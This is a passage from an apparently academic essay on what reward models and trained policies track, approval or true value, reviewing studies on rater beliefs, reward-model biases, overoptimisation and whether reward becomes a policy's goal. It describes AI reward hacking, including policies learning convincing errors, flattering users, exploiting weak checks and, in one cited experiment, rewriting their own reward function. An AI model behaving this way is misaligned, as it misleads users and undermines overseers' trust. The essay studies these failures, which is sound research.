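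Another result concerns how much a score must contain to be safe for a powerful system to maximise. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and brings about whatever outcome a proxy reward ranks highest. They call the result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which is no higher than what an agent that knew nothing could achieve. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

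(1 / p) × D(V, v)

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. The number v is roughly the true reward the agent would get by maximising something unrelated, with an allowance for its variability. D measures how far apart V and v are when each is treated as a biased coin's probability of landing heads. If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the developers would need more than two million comparisons. If p were one in a billion, they would need more than two billion.

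The same paper proves that a proxy with much less information can still do some good if something limits how hard the agent optimises it. The medical assistant, for example, gave accurate answers more often when the company penalised it strongly for drifting from its starting point.

The bound depends on the strong assumption that learning how good one outcome is tells the agent nothing about any other. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, but it still assumes that learning about one group tells the agent nothing about the others. If people's values follow from a modest number of general concepts, this assumption is false, and the bound may greatly exaggerate how much developers have to specify.

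### Working back from what raters believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose correcting raters' judgements by modelling what the raters believe. In one experiment, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the developers know that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can credit the reward to grasping rather than to what the hand actually did.

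Lang and Forré assume that a person values a course of action by adding up its features, each multiplied by how much the person likes it. When the person gives feedback, they use the features they believe are present:

judgement = Σ (believed strength of feature × liking for it)

true value = Σ (actual strength of feature × liking for it)

If we know all the judgements and believed strengths, we can solve for the likings and use them to calculate the true values.

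In the medical-answers case, suppose the company asks its raters how likely they think each answer is to be accurate. Suppose too that convincing errors tell patients what they hope to hear and clumsy errors don't.

| Kind of answer | Believed chance that it is accurate | Welcome? | Fitted score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and welcome | 95% | Yes | 2.94 | 5.7 |
| Accurate but unwelcome | 80% | No | 0.41 | 3.7 |
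| Wrong but convincing | 75% | Yes | 2.20 | 2.0 |
| Wrong and clumsy | 10% | No | −2.20 | 0 |

The fitted scores match these beliefs if the raters value accuracy at about 3.7 and good news at about 2.0, with the same constant added to every answer. The corrected scores use each answer's actual accuracy and leave out the constant. With the raters' verdicts unchanged, unwelcome truths now score 1.7 more than convincing errors, instead of 1.8 less.

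The correction is only as good as the company's knowledge of what the raters believed. The fitted scores would be the same, to within rounding, if the raters valued accuracy at about 6.0 and good news at nothing, and thought that the four kinds of answer were 95%, 53%, 83% and 9% likely to be accurate. The approvals fit both accounts, so the company has to learn the raters' beliefs in some other way. An assumption about those beliefs is the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer can't do without.

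Even complete knowledge of the raters' beliefs may not be enough to infer their values from their feedback. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the raters' true values if every actual combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that people believed they saw. The medical table meets this condition. The condition would fail if some answers recommended a supplement that interfered with blood-pressure tablets and no rater noticed. The feedback would then be consistent with the raters strongly disliking the interaction or strongly liking it.

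Lang and Forré give the example of a reviewer who misses a security hole in a piece of code. If she spots a hole in another piece of code, her feedback reveals how much she dislikes security holes, and the developers can apply this to the code where she missed one. People can get some cases wrong, but they have to recognise each thing they care about in at least one case.

The hardest requirement to meet is a list of the features that people use. One could describe any rater by how much of a single feature, "goodness", she believes each answer has, but the company could use this description only if it already knew how good each answer was. Lang and Forré show that a larger set of features is enough if it can represent everything the real set can and the feedback still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest taking these features from the internal states of a large pretrained model, a preliminary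 proposal that they leave for others to test.

### Values that explain other values

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, thinks that learning values looks harder than it is because researchers treat them as an unstructured list. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He didn't learn this from how the cousin behaves around scorpions. He inferred it from other things that the cousin presumably values, such as not getting hurt.

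On this account, the value of an outcome to a person is what it is worth to them in itself plus the difference they expect it to make to other things they value. Suppose Miriam would give 10 points to avoid having flu, and she believes that a vaccination lowers her risk from 20% to 10%. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, the vaccination is worth 1 point to her. A system that learned only that she likes vaccinations would have no basis for predicting that she would also welcome other protection against flu. If it also learned why she wants the vaccination, it could predict this, as well as her attitude to an epidemic unlike any she had seen.

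This answers part of the worry about means and ends, and gives good reason to doubt that values are as unrelated as the proof about catastrophe assumes. But the underlying ambiguity remains, because Miriam's visit to the clinic could come from liking vaccinations or from disliking flu. To tell which, we would need to know what she would do in a different case, such as if she learned she was already immune, and we would still have to assume that she plans sensibly.

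de Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when someone's values depend on a false belief. In his example, a person values smoking only because they think it has hardly any effect on their health. The AI could help them to smoke, or it could act on what they would want if they knew better. The medical company has to make the same choice when its raters approve of convincing errors. The corrected scores in the table assume that it should go by what they would want if they knew which answers were accurate.

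### Waiting for the outcome

A simpler remedy is to let people judge an answer after they have seen what happened to the patient. Suppose raters who know the outcome approve of 95% of accurate answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the company collects ratings this way for a randomly chosen share of its answers. If that share is 25%, unwelcome truths and convincing errors have the same approval rate, about 69%. If it is larger, unwelcome truths have the higher rate.

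The calculation is encouraging because it shows that outcomes can correct a reward model without a record for every patient. In the derivation, the raters now judge by both what they saw at first and what they saw later, so their estimate is closer to the real value. Some error remains because they still judge by what they have observed. The records won't include a side effect that appears after twenty years, and patients care about more than recovery. Some would rather not have heard the prognosis, for example. An assistant could also learn to improve the records without helping patients, by discouraging them from reporting symptoms, just as tampering with the camera improved the video of the diamond.

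### When the concept proves mistaken

All these remedies assume that the things people value exist. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is defined in terms of one model of the world, and which then replaces that model with a better one. If the new model contains nothing that corresponds to the old goal, the agent can't plan until it has decided what the goal now means. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that designers need a well-defined procedure for resolving it.

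Losing a belief in ghosts can cause a mild or severe crisis, depending on how much of a person's values depend on it. Someone who only lights incense for ghosts can stop, or carry on because she likes the smell. But if her reasons for being honest, working hard and not murdering her relatives all refer to the wishes of her ancestors' ghosts, she may not trust her own first reaction to learning that there are no ghosts. Predicting that reaction perfectly would not be enough for an AI to determine what she would value after thinking it through.

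Depression is a less exotic case. Many people talk about it as one hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that keep each other going. An AI with this more detailed model might have no single variable for depression. Giving up the better model would be a mistake, and aiming to convince people that their depression had gone would be a worse one.

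One proposal is that the AI should use whichever model would best track what people care about, by their own standards. A patient can believe that a good psychiatrist judges her depression better than she does, and she could come to trust an AI for similar reasons. But the standard has to be whether the AI's estimate matches her real condition, rather than her opinion of it.

Raters can also approve of answers because of things that don't exist. Suppose they like advice that they think flushes toxins from the body, but nothing in the body matches what they mean by "toxins". Even if the company knew their beliefs perfectly, it couldn't tell what the corrected score should be, because no answer has the feature they are rewarding. The company would have to ask why they wanted the toxins gone, and they would probably say they wanted to feel well. De Font-Reaulx's structure is useful here because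 a value that depends on a mistaken concept can often be replaced by the value behind it, but only if the chain of reasons ends in something real.

### What each theory is committed to

On a causal or informational theory, ratings alone can't make a score about value itself, so the company would need an independent connection to value, such as data on patients' outcomes. Teleosemantics leads to a similar answer, because training on ratings rewards copying the raters' mistakes. A score could acquire the function of tracking value only if something other than the raters' opinions sometimes corrected it.

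The inherited-reference view gives more reason for hope. A language model may already have a concept of a good answer and another of an answer that people think is good. The ratings would then only have to select one of the two, rather than build a concept of value from nothing. A few cases in which the raters learned that they had been wrong might be enough to select the concept of a good answer. However, the ratings in the medical table would select the wrong concept.

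Interpretationists must accept that whether a model has learned about value depends partly on charity, which no data could justify. Deflationists will regard the two models in the derivation as just two predictions about new cases.

Some evidence, such as the result of the textbook test, would matter on nearly all these views. Developers could also keep the answer the same but change the prompt's description of the raters, calling them doctors in one test and anxious patients in another. The score should change if it depends on what the raters would believe, but not if it depends on accuracy. If the network had separate states for "this is accurate" and "people would think this accurate", developers could edit each in turn. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes a related search for activation patterns that indicate the truth even when a model's output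 is false.

Such tests can use only cases where the developers know the truth. A model that simulated a well-informed expert, instead of an ordinary rater, would pass every test and go wrong only where the expert did. To rule out such a model, developers would need to understand how the network computes its score, or wait until somebody discovers that the experts were mistaken.

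## What trained reward models track when approval and value come apart

On most medical questions, ranking answers by accuracy would give the same order as ranking them by approval. Both would put an accurate answer that people welcome above a badly written, inaccurate one, so a reward model that gets such pairs right could be tracking either. To tell which, an experimenter has to present cases that separate two features that occurred together in training, and see which one the score follows.

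If a reward model's score follows approval when approval and accuracy differ, that doesn't settle what the score is about, since it could still be a bad estimate of accuracy. But the result does show how much error that interpretation would have to explain. The experimenter also needs separate measures of approval and value in the new cases, and most studies have only one. The score may also follow neither, because it depends on some feature of the text, such as length, that accompanied both in the training data.

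### Tying a value to a surface preference

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a clean experiment of this kind, although on language models rather than reward models. It tests whether a model that sees someone's choices picks up the value behind them or a surface preference that happens to accompany that value.

In one example, a user chooses between two AI tools for reviewing legal contracts. One puts avoiding harm first and adapts to its user. The other puts correcting past errors first and always works the same way. The user picks the first tool and makes the same kind of choice in every other example in the prompt, so the choices could equally well reflect a concern for avoiding harm or a preference for adaptive tools.

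The test question then swaps the features, and the model has to predict whether the user will choose a harm-avoiding tool that never adapts or an error-correcting tool that adapts. The score is the fraction of questions on which the model predicts the option with the user's value. A model that always goes by the value scores 1, one that always goes by the surface preference scores 0, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

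The values were six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. For the surface preferences, a language model generated 38 contrasts, such as formal versus informal address. The researchers kept the 20 that people rated as shallow and widely applicable, with neither side obviously better. They built 400 combinations across eight areas, including healthcare and finance, and gave the models between 5 and 40 example choices before each question.

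All nine models scored below chance, averaging 0.30, so they followed the surface preference about 70% of the time. Scores ranged from about 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. More examples made almost no difference. Larger models did slightly worse overall, but this varied by family. Llama 3 scored 0.37 with 8 billion parameters and 0.24 with 70 billion, while the larger of the two Gemini models outscored the smaller. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because they often focused on the surface features when reasoning. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

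It is less clear that the models were making a mistake. The examples support both explanations equally, and someone who has picked the adaptive tool forty times may really like adaptive tools. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the option with the value isn't always reasonable. They checked that people could recognise the values in the options, and people who were told a user's value predicted the intended choice 91% of the time. But nobody gave people the same test as the models, so there is no human score to compare with 0.30. The models were also asked what the user would choose, not what would be good for them, so even a perfect score would show only that the model used values to predict approval.

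The result only partly applies to reward models. The nine models were given their examples in a prompt, which doesn't change their weights, whereas training a reward model updates its weights over thousands of comparisons. A value and a surface feature also seldom match perfectly in real comparisons, so training usually provides some evidence about which one matters. But reward models start out as language models, so if language models tend to pick the more obvious of two explanations that fit equally well, reward models may do the same where their comparisons don't distinguish the two.

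### Information inside reward models

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what reward models encode internally. Its benchmark, MRMBench, covers six dimensions of preference: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each dimension, the researchers trained a linear probe on a frozen reward model's final hidden states, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers. The easier version of the benchmark has two labels per dimension, such as "correct" and "incorrect", and the harder version has three.

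In the easier version, the best reward model, built on Llama 3.1, averaged 79.6% across the six dimensions and scored 72.6% on correctness. A Llama 3.1 chat model without reward-model training averaged 75.2% and scored 69.4% on correctness. Most of what the probes found was therefore available before reward-model training. Some of it may have come from Meta's earlier tuning of the chat model on human preferences rather than from pretraining.

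Some of the small differences between models may mean very little. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and two scored exactly 54.5% on harmlessness. A probe would produce this pattern if it always predicted the more common label, whatever the hidden state. Huo and colleagues merged some labels partly to avoid lopsided classes, but some classes may still be lopsided.

A probe can recover correctness from the chat model nearly as well as from the reward model, even though the chat model has no reward score. Successfully probing a reward model for correctness therefore can't show that its score depends on that information.

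Huo and colleagues try to identify which dimensions a score relies on by measuring how close an answer's hidden state is to the typical states for each label. If it is close to the typical state for harmless or harmful answers, for example, they infer that harmlessness mattered to the score. Using this method to judge how far to trust each score improved a policy's win rate by 5.2 percentage points on a common test of chatbot answers. The distances are therefore useful, but they also reflect differences that don't affect the score. To show that a score relies on correctness, researchers would have to edit the hidden state, as they did with Othello-GPT.

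### The best and worst words

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma.

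Two models from the same developer scored words and other tokens differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to words such as "freedom", "opportunity" and "discovery". The lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of computer code in the Llama-based one. Both models gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups.

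The researchers then asked for the *worst* thing ever. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so the order wasn't simply reversed. That makes sense if the score reflects how acceptable an answer is rather than how good the thing it names is. More common words also tended to score higher. After adjusting for how positive each word was, this held in eight of the ten models for the "worst" question, but only two for a similar question about the "best" thing.

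Christian and colleagues compared the scores with human opinion using data from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices from about 12,500 users. The average rank correlation between a reward model and the users was 0.29, which means they agreed on the order of roughly 65% of pairs. Two reward models typically agreed on about 78%. Some items were ranked very differently. Among more than 7,000 items, the users ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it around 6,600th on average.

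This may be because words for minority groups appear often in the hateful answers that raters rejected, and the model learned to penalize those words when the raters were objecting to the insults. If so, the score is wrong about approval as well as value, since the raters may never have disapproved of a neutral mention of the group.

EloEverything's users don't represent the public, and they aren't the people whose choices trained the models. They also saw pictures and ranked the things themselves, while the models scored one-word answers. Such answers are unlike most of what a reward model scores, so the experiment is better evidence of how the models generalize from their training than of how they behave in ordinary use.

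### What the base model contributes

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" might come from the preference data or from the language models on which the reward models were built. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this by training reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with the same comparisons and settings. During training, they measured how the reward models scored words that psychologists classify as concerning agency, such as "success", or communion, such as "friends".

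The reward model built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than the one built on Gemma. When the models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped closing. In further runs, the gap largely disappeared only after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. With a third base model, Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, although they were trained with a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

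The same contrast was present before any reward training, in the probabilities the base models assigned to these words. The researchers paired each Llama 3 chat model they tested with each Gemma 2 chat model, and in all 21 pairings Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love". Across the ten existing reward models, the choice of base model had a medium-sized effect. The experiments again used very short answers, so the effect on a full medical answer could be smaller or different.

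This shows that the preference data alone didn't determine the scores. Presumably few of the comparisons bore much on whether love is greater than freedom, and the base model determined the scores that the comparisons left open. Similarly, if a medical company trained a reward model only on easy questions, where approval and accuracy agree, then which of the two the score followed when they differed might depend on the company's choice of base model.

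### Length, jargon and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests surface features directly. The researchers used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more jargon-heavy, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared how often reward models and people preferred the rewritten version. They tested four reward models, all trained on the same data, and three commercial language models acting as judges.

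Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human raters about 40% of the time. The disagreement was lowest for lists, at around 15%, because people liked lists too. For jargon and vagueness it was over 50%.

Part of this disagreement would occur even if a reward model fitted its raters perfectly. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. If the two answers differ in nothing else that matters, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the one with jargon a lead of ln(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18. Even with this very small lead, the answer with jargon has the higher score every time. A majority of three such raters would choose it only 57% of the time, so a perfectly fitted model would disagree with the majority in 43% of these pairs.

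This can't account for disagreement above 50%, because a perfectly fitted model would match the majority's preference at least half the time. So on jargon and vagueness, the scores differ from what the people in the experiment approved of. Those people may have had different tastes from the raters behind the training data, but the models probably also relied too heavily on features only weakly connected to approval.

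The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, roughly half the time. But in one set of tests they disagreed with people about which flattering answers were better in 41% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. The language models used as judges preferred the flattering version more often than people did, 75% to 85% of the time. A company that replaces its raters with such a judge could therefore reward flattery more than its raters did.

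Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the biases by adding training pairs in which a good answer beat a worse one that also had the unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original models already favoured flattery slightly less than people did and the correction widened that gap. The researchers count this as overcorrection because they judge the models by what people prefer. A medical company that thought flattery was bad for patients might count it as an improvement.

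Reward models also fail to predict a fair amount of human approval. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models on a set of human choices between chatbot answers. None reached 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving the models each answer's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal, raised the best score to 0.84. Raters' inconsistency limits how well any model can score, but the improvement shows that it wasn't the only limit on these models.

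### Optimising against the score

These errors matter more once a company trains a policy on the score, because training also favours answers that score highly by mistake. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the standard measurement of this effect. They used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised answers against those models, and scored the results with the gold model. They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which reflects how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. As the divergence grew, the gold score rose roughly with its square root, then levelled off and fell.

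Later work has extended this in several directions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the effect depends on the amount of data. In their idealised model, the most that true quality can improve is roughly proportional to

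√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more improvement and risks making things worse.

They tested the data part of the formula using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with up to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They sampled up to 8,192 answers to a question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The best gold score they could reach followed the predicted curve closely, even when they added enough noise to reverse the results of a third of the comparisons. But for the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. By the formula, using 500 times as many comparisons raises the best reachable gold score by only about 40%, since √(log 300,000 / log 600) is 1.4.

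The gold model in these curves both provides the comparisons and measures the results, so it corresponds to the raters' approval. When the gold score falls, the policy is getting worse by the raters' own standards, although the curves are often read as showing how optimising a score undermines what people really want. In the medical-answers case, a policy that replaced unwelcome truths with convincing errors would gain approval, so its gold score would rise while patients got worse advice. Aouad and colleagues' formula describes how slowly the gap between score and approval closes as comparisons are added. It doesn't apply to the gap between approval and value, which would remain even if M were infinite.

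An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues comes closer to measuring value, because the true reward was whether an answer was correct. They trained a small language model on school mathematics problems, with another small model as the judge. Although the judge could see the right answer, the trained model's accuracy eventually collapsed. The researchers prevented this by penalising steep gradients, which kept the trained model away from narrow peaks in the reward. The idea is that if a tiny change to an answer greatly changes its reward, the reward is probably wrong there.

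They note that their argument doesn't cover broad regions where the reward is wrong. Convincing errors are probably such a region, since raters approve nearly all of them, not just a few with odd wording. Avoiding narrow peaks might therefore stop a policy from fooling a judge with strange formatting but do little to stop it from falsely reassuring patients.

### How the theories would describe the results

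What counts as a mistake in these experiments depends on what the score is about.

| Finding | If the score is about approval | If the score is about value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models favour jargon and vague answers more than people do | Mistaken | Mistaken, unless people undervalue these answers |
| Reward models favour flattery about as often as people do | Right about how often, but often wrong about which answers | Mistaken wherever flattery makes an answer worse |
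| Words for minority groups score very low | Probably mistaken | Mistaken |
| Models trained on the same choices rank "love" and "freedom" differently | At least one is mistaken | Perhaps neither is, if the two can't be ranked |
| A judge that can see the right answer rewards wrong ones | Correct about the judge's own approval | Mistaken |

Few of these findings resemble the medical-answers case, where the score matched approval exactly and departed from accuracy. Real scores often depart from both. This weakens one argument that a score is about approval, which is that this reading never requires us to call the score mistaken. But it doesn't much support the view that a score is about value, because favoring jargon more than people do doesn't make a score track accuracy any better.

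Shea's version of teleosemantics can accommodate most of the results, because a score that relies too much on jargon fails at the task of predicting raters' choices and so counts as an error. On Neander's theory, the same score may not be an error, and the experiments would show what the score represents rather than how often it is wrong.

According to some informational theories, a score is about whatever it is most strongly connected with. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten answers, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with one strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. If the score is most strongly connected with style, these theories also imply that it is about style. That seems a poor account of a model that also separates helpful answers from useless ones, although it may be right for some narrow range of answers.

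A probe can find information about correctness in a model that nobody has trained to give scores, and a base model's leanings persist through reward training. These findings are encouraging for someone who thinks reference comes from human language, because a score could inherit a concept of harm from pretraining only if something from pretraining still affected it. But the leanings that Christian and colleagues traced are differences in how likely each base model is to produce certain words. Llama's leaning towards "Freedom" isn't a judgement that freedom is the greatest thing, and it doesn't show that the score refers to freedom or greatness.

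An interpretationist has to weigh all of these errors together. Many of a real model's scores count as errors whether we interpret it as tracking approval or accuracy, so approval should fit better by a smaller margin than in the medical-answers case, but nobody has measured that margin. A deflationist would say nobody needs to, because all that matters is how the scores differ from verdicts or outcomes.

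The findings don't rule out any of these theories, because each theory can treat the same departure as an error or as part of the content. The finding about base models poses the greatest challenge to the view that the comparisons alone determine what a score is about. Anyone who holds that view has to say that two models with opposite rankings have the same content and that at least one of them is wrong.

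A sharper test would apply the design of the Deep Value Benchmark to reward models. Researchers could train several reward models from different base models on medical questions where every approved answer was accurate and every rejected answer was wrong. They would then run the textbook test on accurate answers that people dislike and wrong answers that people find convincing. If the results depended on the base model, the approvals would not have determined what the scores tracked, even though they contained no mistakes.

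## Does a model that represents human values pursue them?

A trained policy could understand human values without pursuing them, just as a con artist may understand what would be good for his victims better than they do and yet not want it for them. Suppose the medical company fixed every fault in its reward model, so that the score was about accuracy and was nearly always right. A policy trained on that score would probably learn a lot about which answers are accurate, but it might use this knowledge to pursue something else.

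A theory of belief-like content can't settle what a policy pursues. A patient wants to get well mainly when she is ill, so her desire is evidence that she is ill. On a simple informational theory, the desire would therefore be about illness, but it is about recovery. A goal's content is imperative, so it must depend on what the goal leads to.

### What makes a state a goal

Millikan explains goals, like beliefs, by the systems that use them. The systems that use a goal have the function of making the world match it. A honeybee's dance is both indicative and imperative because it shows other bees where the nectar is and sends them there. A creature can have a goal that goes unsatisfied for its whole life, as long as goals of that kind produced their results often enough in the past for evolution or learning to preserve them.

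In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske looked at learning within a single life. He treated thirst as a state that makes water reinforcing. A thirsty rat that finds water after pressing a lever will press the lever again, but a rat that isn't thirsty learns little from the same event. On his account, thirst is a desire for water because water is the result that reinforces the rat's behaviour when it is thirsty. Papineau's account is similar, except that the result can also be one that evolution favoured.

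In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that to want something is to represent it as a reward. He defines reward by its role in a kind of learning in which representing an outcome produces a signal that strengthens the behaviour that led to it. On this theory, a chatbot with frozen weights probably wants nothing while it talks to patients, because nothing it represents produces a learning signal. During training, the signal comes from the reward model, which is outside the policy. If we counted the two networks as one learner, it would want whatever the reward model represents as good, so establishing what the score represents would also establish what the learner wants. That goal would disappear when the company separated the policy from the reward model.

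### Whether a final goal can be learned

Another argument, an old one, holds that no system could learn human values as goals in their own right. Petersen's *Machines learning values* (2020) traces it to Aristotle and Hume and adapts it to machines. A learner adjusts itself in response to error, so a random change to someone's brain isn't learning, even if it improves them. An error is a gap between how things are and how they should be, so the learner must already have a standard. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen above its knights because keeping the queen usually helped it win, and it will give up the queen if that wins the game. It had no further standard by which to learn that winning was worthwhile, and if it had, winning would have been only a means of meeting that standard.

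Petersen also puts the argument in terms of a goal's content. An animal's goal of gathering purple berries is imperative because it directs what the animal does, and indicative because it amounts to a hypothesis that purple berries are nourishing. Experience can refute the hypothesis and so change the goal. A final goal, which a system pursues for its own sake, contains no hypothesis, so experience can't correct it.

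Nick Bostrom's reply is that a system can keep one fixed goal and learn what it involves. He imagines an AI whose goal is to realise the values that somebody has described in a sealed envelope. The AI considers many possible value functions U and judges a state of the world w by

Σ U(w) × P(U is the right one, given w)

The AI might give one candidate a probability of 3% and another 17%, and revise these probabilities as it learns about the person who wrote the description. Its behaviour could change completely, but learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal" (Bostrom, quoted in Petersen).

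This would suit the medical company, because a policy that aimed to do whatever is good for patients could treat raters' approval as fallible evidence of what is good for them. But Bostrom's reply assumes that the system's goal already refers to the contents of the envelope. The company would have to give its policy a goal that refers to what is good for patients, and it has only a score to do that with.

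Petersen raises a different worry, which he calls "thinkful wishing" because it reverses wishful thinking. People who do it change their desires to fit what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are probably sour. A system that revises its estimate of its own goal is under pressure to do the same. Because reassurance is easy to provide, the medical policy might come to represent patients as mostly valuing reassurance.

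Even so, Petersen thinks people do learn final goals, by making vague ones more specific. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge either replaces the goal of hoarding money with that of spreading good cheer, or discovers what the happiness he always wanted consists in. Petersen is willing to call both learning. Overall coherence among a person's beliefs and aims guides the change, and any of them may be revised to fit the others.

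Even a vague goal has to be about the right thing, and Petersen proposes to achieve this by blending several cues. Dretske argued that a state that responds to several different cues represents what they have in common, and Petersen suggests that goals work in a similar way. An AI rewarded only for the sight of smiles could fill the world with pictures of them. If its rewards also depended on laughter, contented sighs, people's own reports, brain scans and the absence of coercion, it might have to look for what they all have in common.

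The blend also needs rules for trading one value against another. Petersen illustrates this with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between Harvard and Columbia. Petersen imagines that Harvard scored 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia 5, 6 and 9. Columbia wins on the unweighted total, by 20 to 19. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61, and with weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Petersen takes people's anxiety over such choices as a sign that some weightings are better than others. He also admits that nobody knows which simple values, in which mixture, would add up to a good complex one. He calls this the "recipe problem", and with a very powerful system there might be no second attempt at solving it.

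Blending several sources of reward would probably help the medical company. But a policy could learn a separate trick for each source without representing what they have in common. Petersen hopes the policy would find the common cause, but that is a prediction about how networks generalise, and it needs testing.

The argument that final goals cannot be learned is also weaker when applied to policies, because Petersen is discussing a system that revises its own goals. When a company trains a policy, an algorithm outside the policy changes its weights, and the policy needs no standard of its own. It could end up with a final goal that it never had any reason to adopt, much as evolution gave people a liking for sugar.

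### Four things the medical policy might aim at

Training could produce a medical policy that aims for a high score, the raters' approval, accuracy (the value the company cares about), or something that usually goes along with all three, such as telling patients what they hope to hear. Suppose again that the true answer is unwelcome for a third of questions, and that the policy can always find the kind of answer it aims for.

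A policy that aims at accuracy scores 2.94 on the questions with welcome answers and 0.41 on the others, for an average of 2.10. One that aims at approval gives the same accurate answers to the first group and convincing errors to the second, for an average of 2.69. A policy that aims to reassure patients gives the same answers as the approval policy, and so does one that aims at the score, unless it finds a way to fool the reward model that wouldn't fool raters. Training therefore favours the other three aims over accuracy by about 0.60 a question, but it doesn't favour any of those three over the others. If the company used only easy questions, all four policies would score 2.94.

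On Dretske's and Papineau's theories, the content of the policy's goal depends on which result training reinforced. In this example, training reinforced high scores, approval and reassurance together, so, as in the frog example, the history does not determine which of them the goal is about.

### Reward as a cause of goals

The forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* concerns Alex Turner's argument that it is usually a mistake to assume, as many people do, that reinforcement learning must produce a system that wants reward. Turner points out that in the algorithms commonly used to train policies, reward is a number that determines how to change the weights, strengthening whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour. If the medical policy gave a good answer because it connected a patient's cough with her new blood-pressure tablets, training strengthens that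 connection. Computations about the score get stronger only if they helped produce the answer.

Turner argues that selecting for policies that get a lot of reward need not produce policies that seek reward. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet most people don't make that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. He adds that a capable system with some other aim would have a reason not to become a reward-seeker, since it would then stop pursuing its current aim.

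Some mathematical results guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward, but they typically require the learner to try every action many times. Turner's example is that nobody is compelled to travel across the world for a drug they have never taken, however rewarding it would be.

He defines a reward-seeker as a policy that would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A policy that passes a programming exercise by exploiting weak checks isn't necessarily a reward-seeker, because it may only have found an unintended way to do what it took the task to be. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, a model that had already been rewarded for flattery and minor cheating got the chance to rewrite its own reward function, and did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

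Turner has since given up part of the argument. In 2022 he thought that a system early in training wouldn't know about reward, so it would have no thoughts of reward to strengthen. But before reinforcement learning begins, language models have already been trained on text about reward, graders and AI systems that cheat. A policy could think "the grader will like this" from the start, and reinforcement learning would strengthen the thought whenever it led to a high score. The writer Gwern has argued, against Turner, that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A system that can model its own situation may learn an inner procedure that works out what earns reward and does it, even if the algorithm that trained it did no planning.

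Both sides can accept that the definition of reinforcement learning does not make reward the policy's goal. This also counts against a theory of content on which the policy's goal can be inferred directly from the reward function.

### When reward itself becomes the target

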